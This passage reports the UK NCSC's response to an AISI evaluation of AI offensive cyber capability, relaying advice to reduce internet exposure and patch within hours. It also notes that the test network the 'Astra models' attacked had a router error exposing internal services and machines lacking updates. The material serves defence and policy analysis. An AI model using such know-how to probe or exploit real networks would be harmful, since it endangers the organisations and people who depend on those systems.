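Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published its results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC tells all organisations that their risk has changed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advises them to reassess that risk, expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

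This advice doesn't require an accurate attack forecast, because fewer exposed services and faster updates are useful whether or not attacks double next year. It also addresses two weaknesses in the test network, where a router error exposed internal services and the machines lacked updates from September onwards. AISI hasn't published runs with both corrected, so nobody knows how much the recommended measures would have slowed the Astra models. Updates can't protect against a flaw that the model is the first to find.
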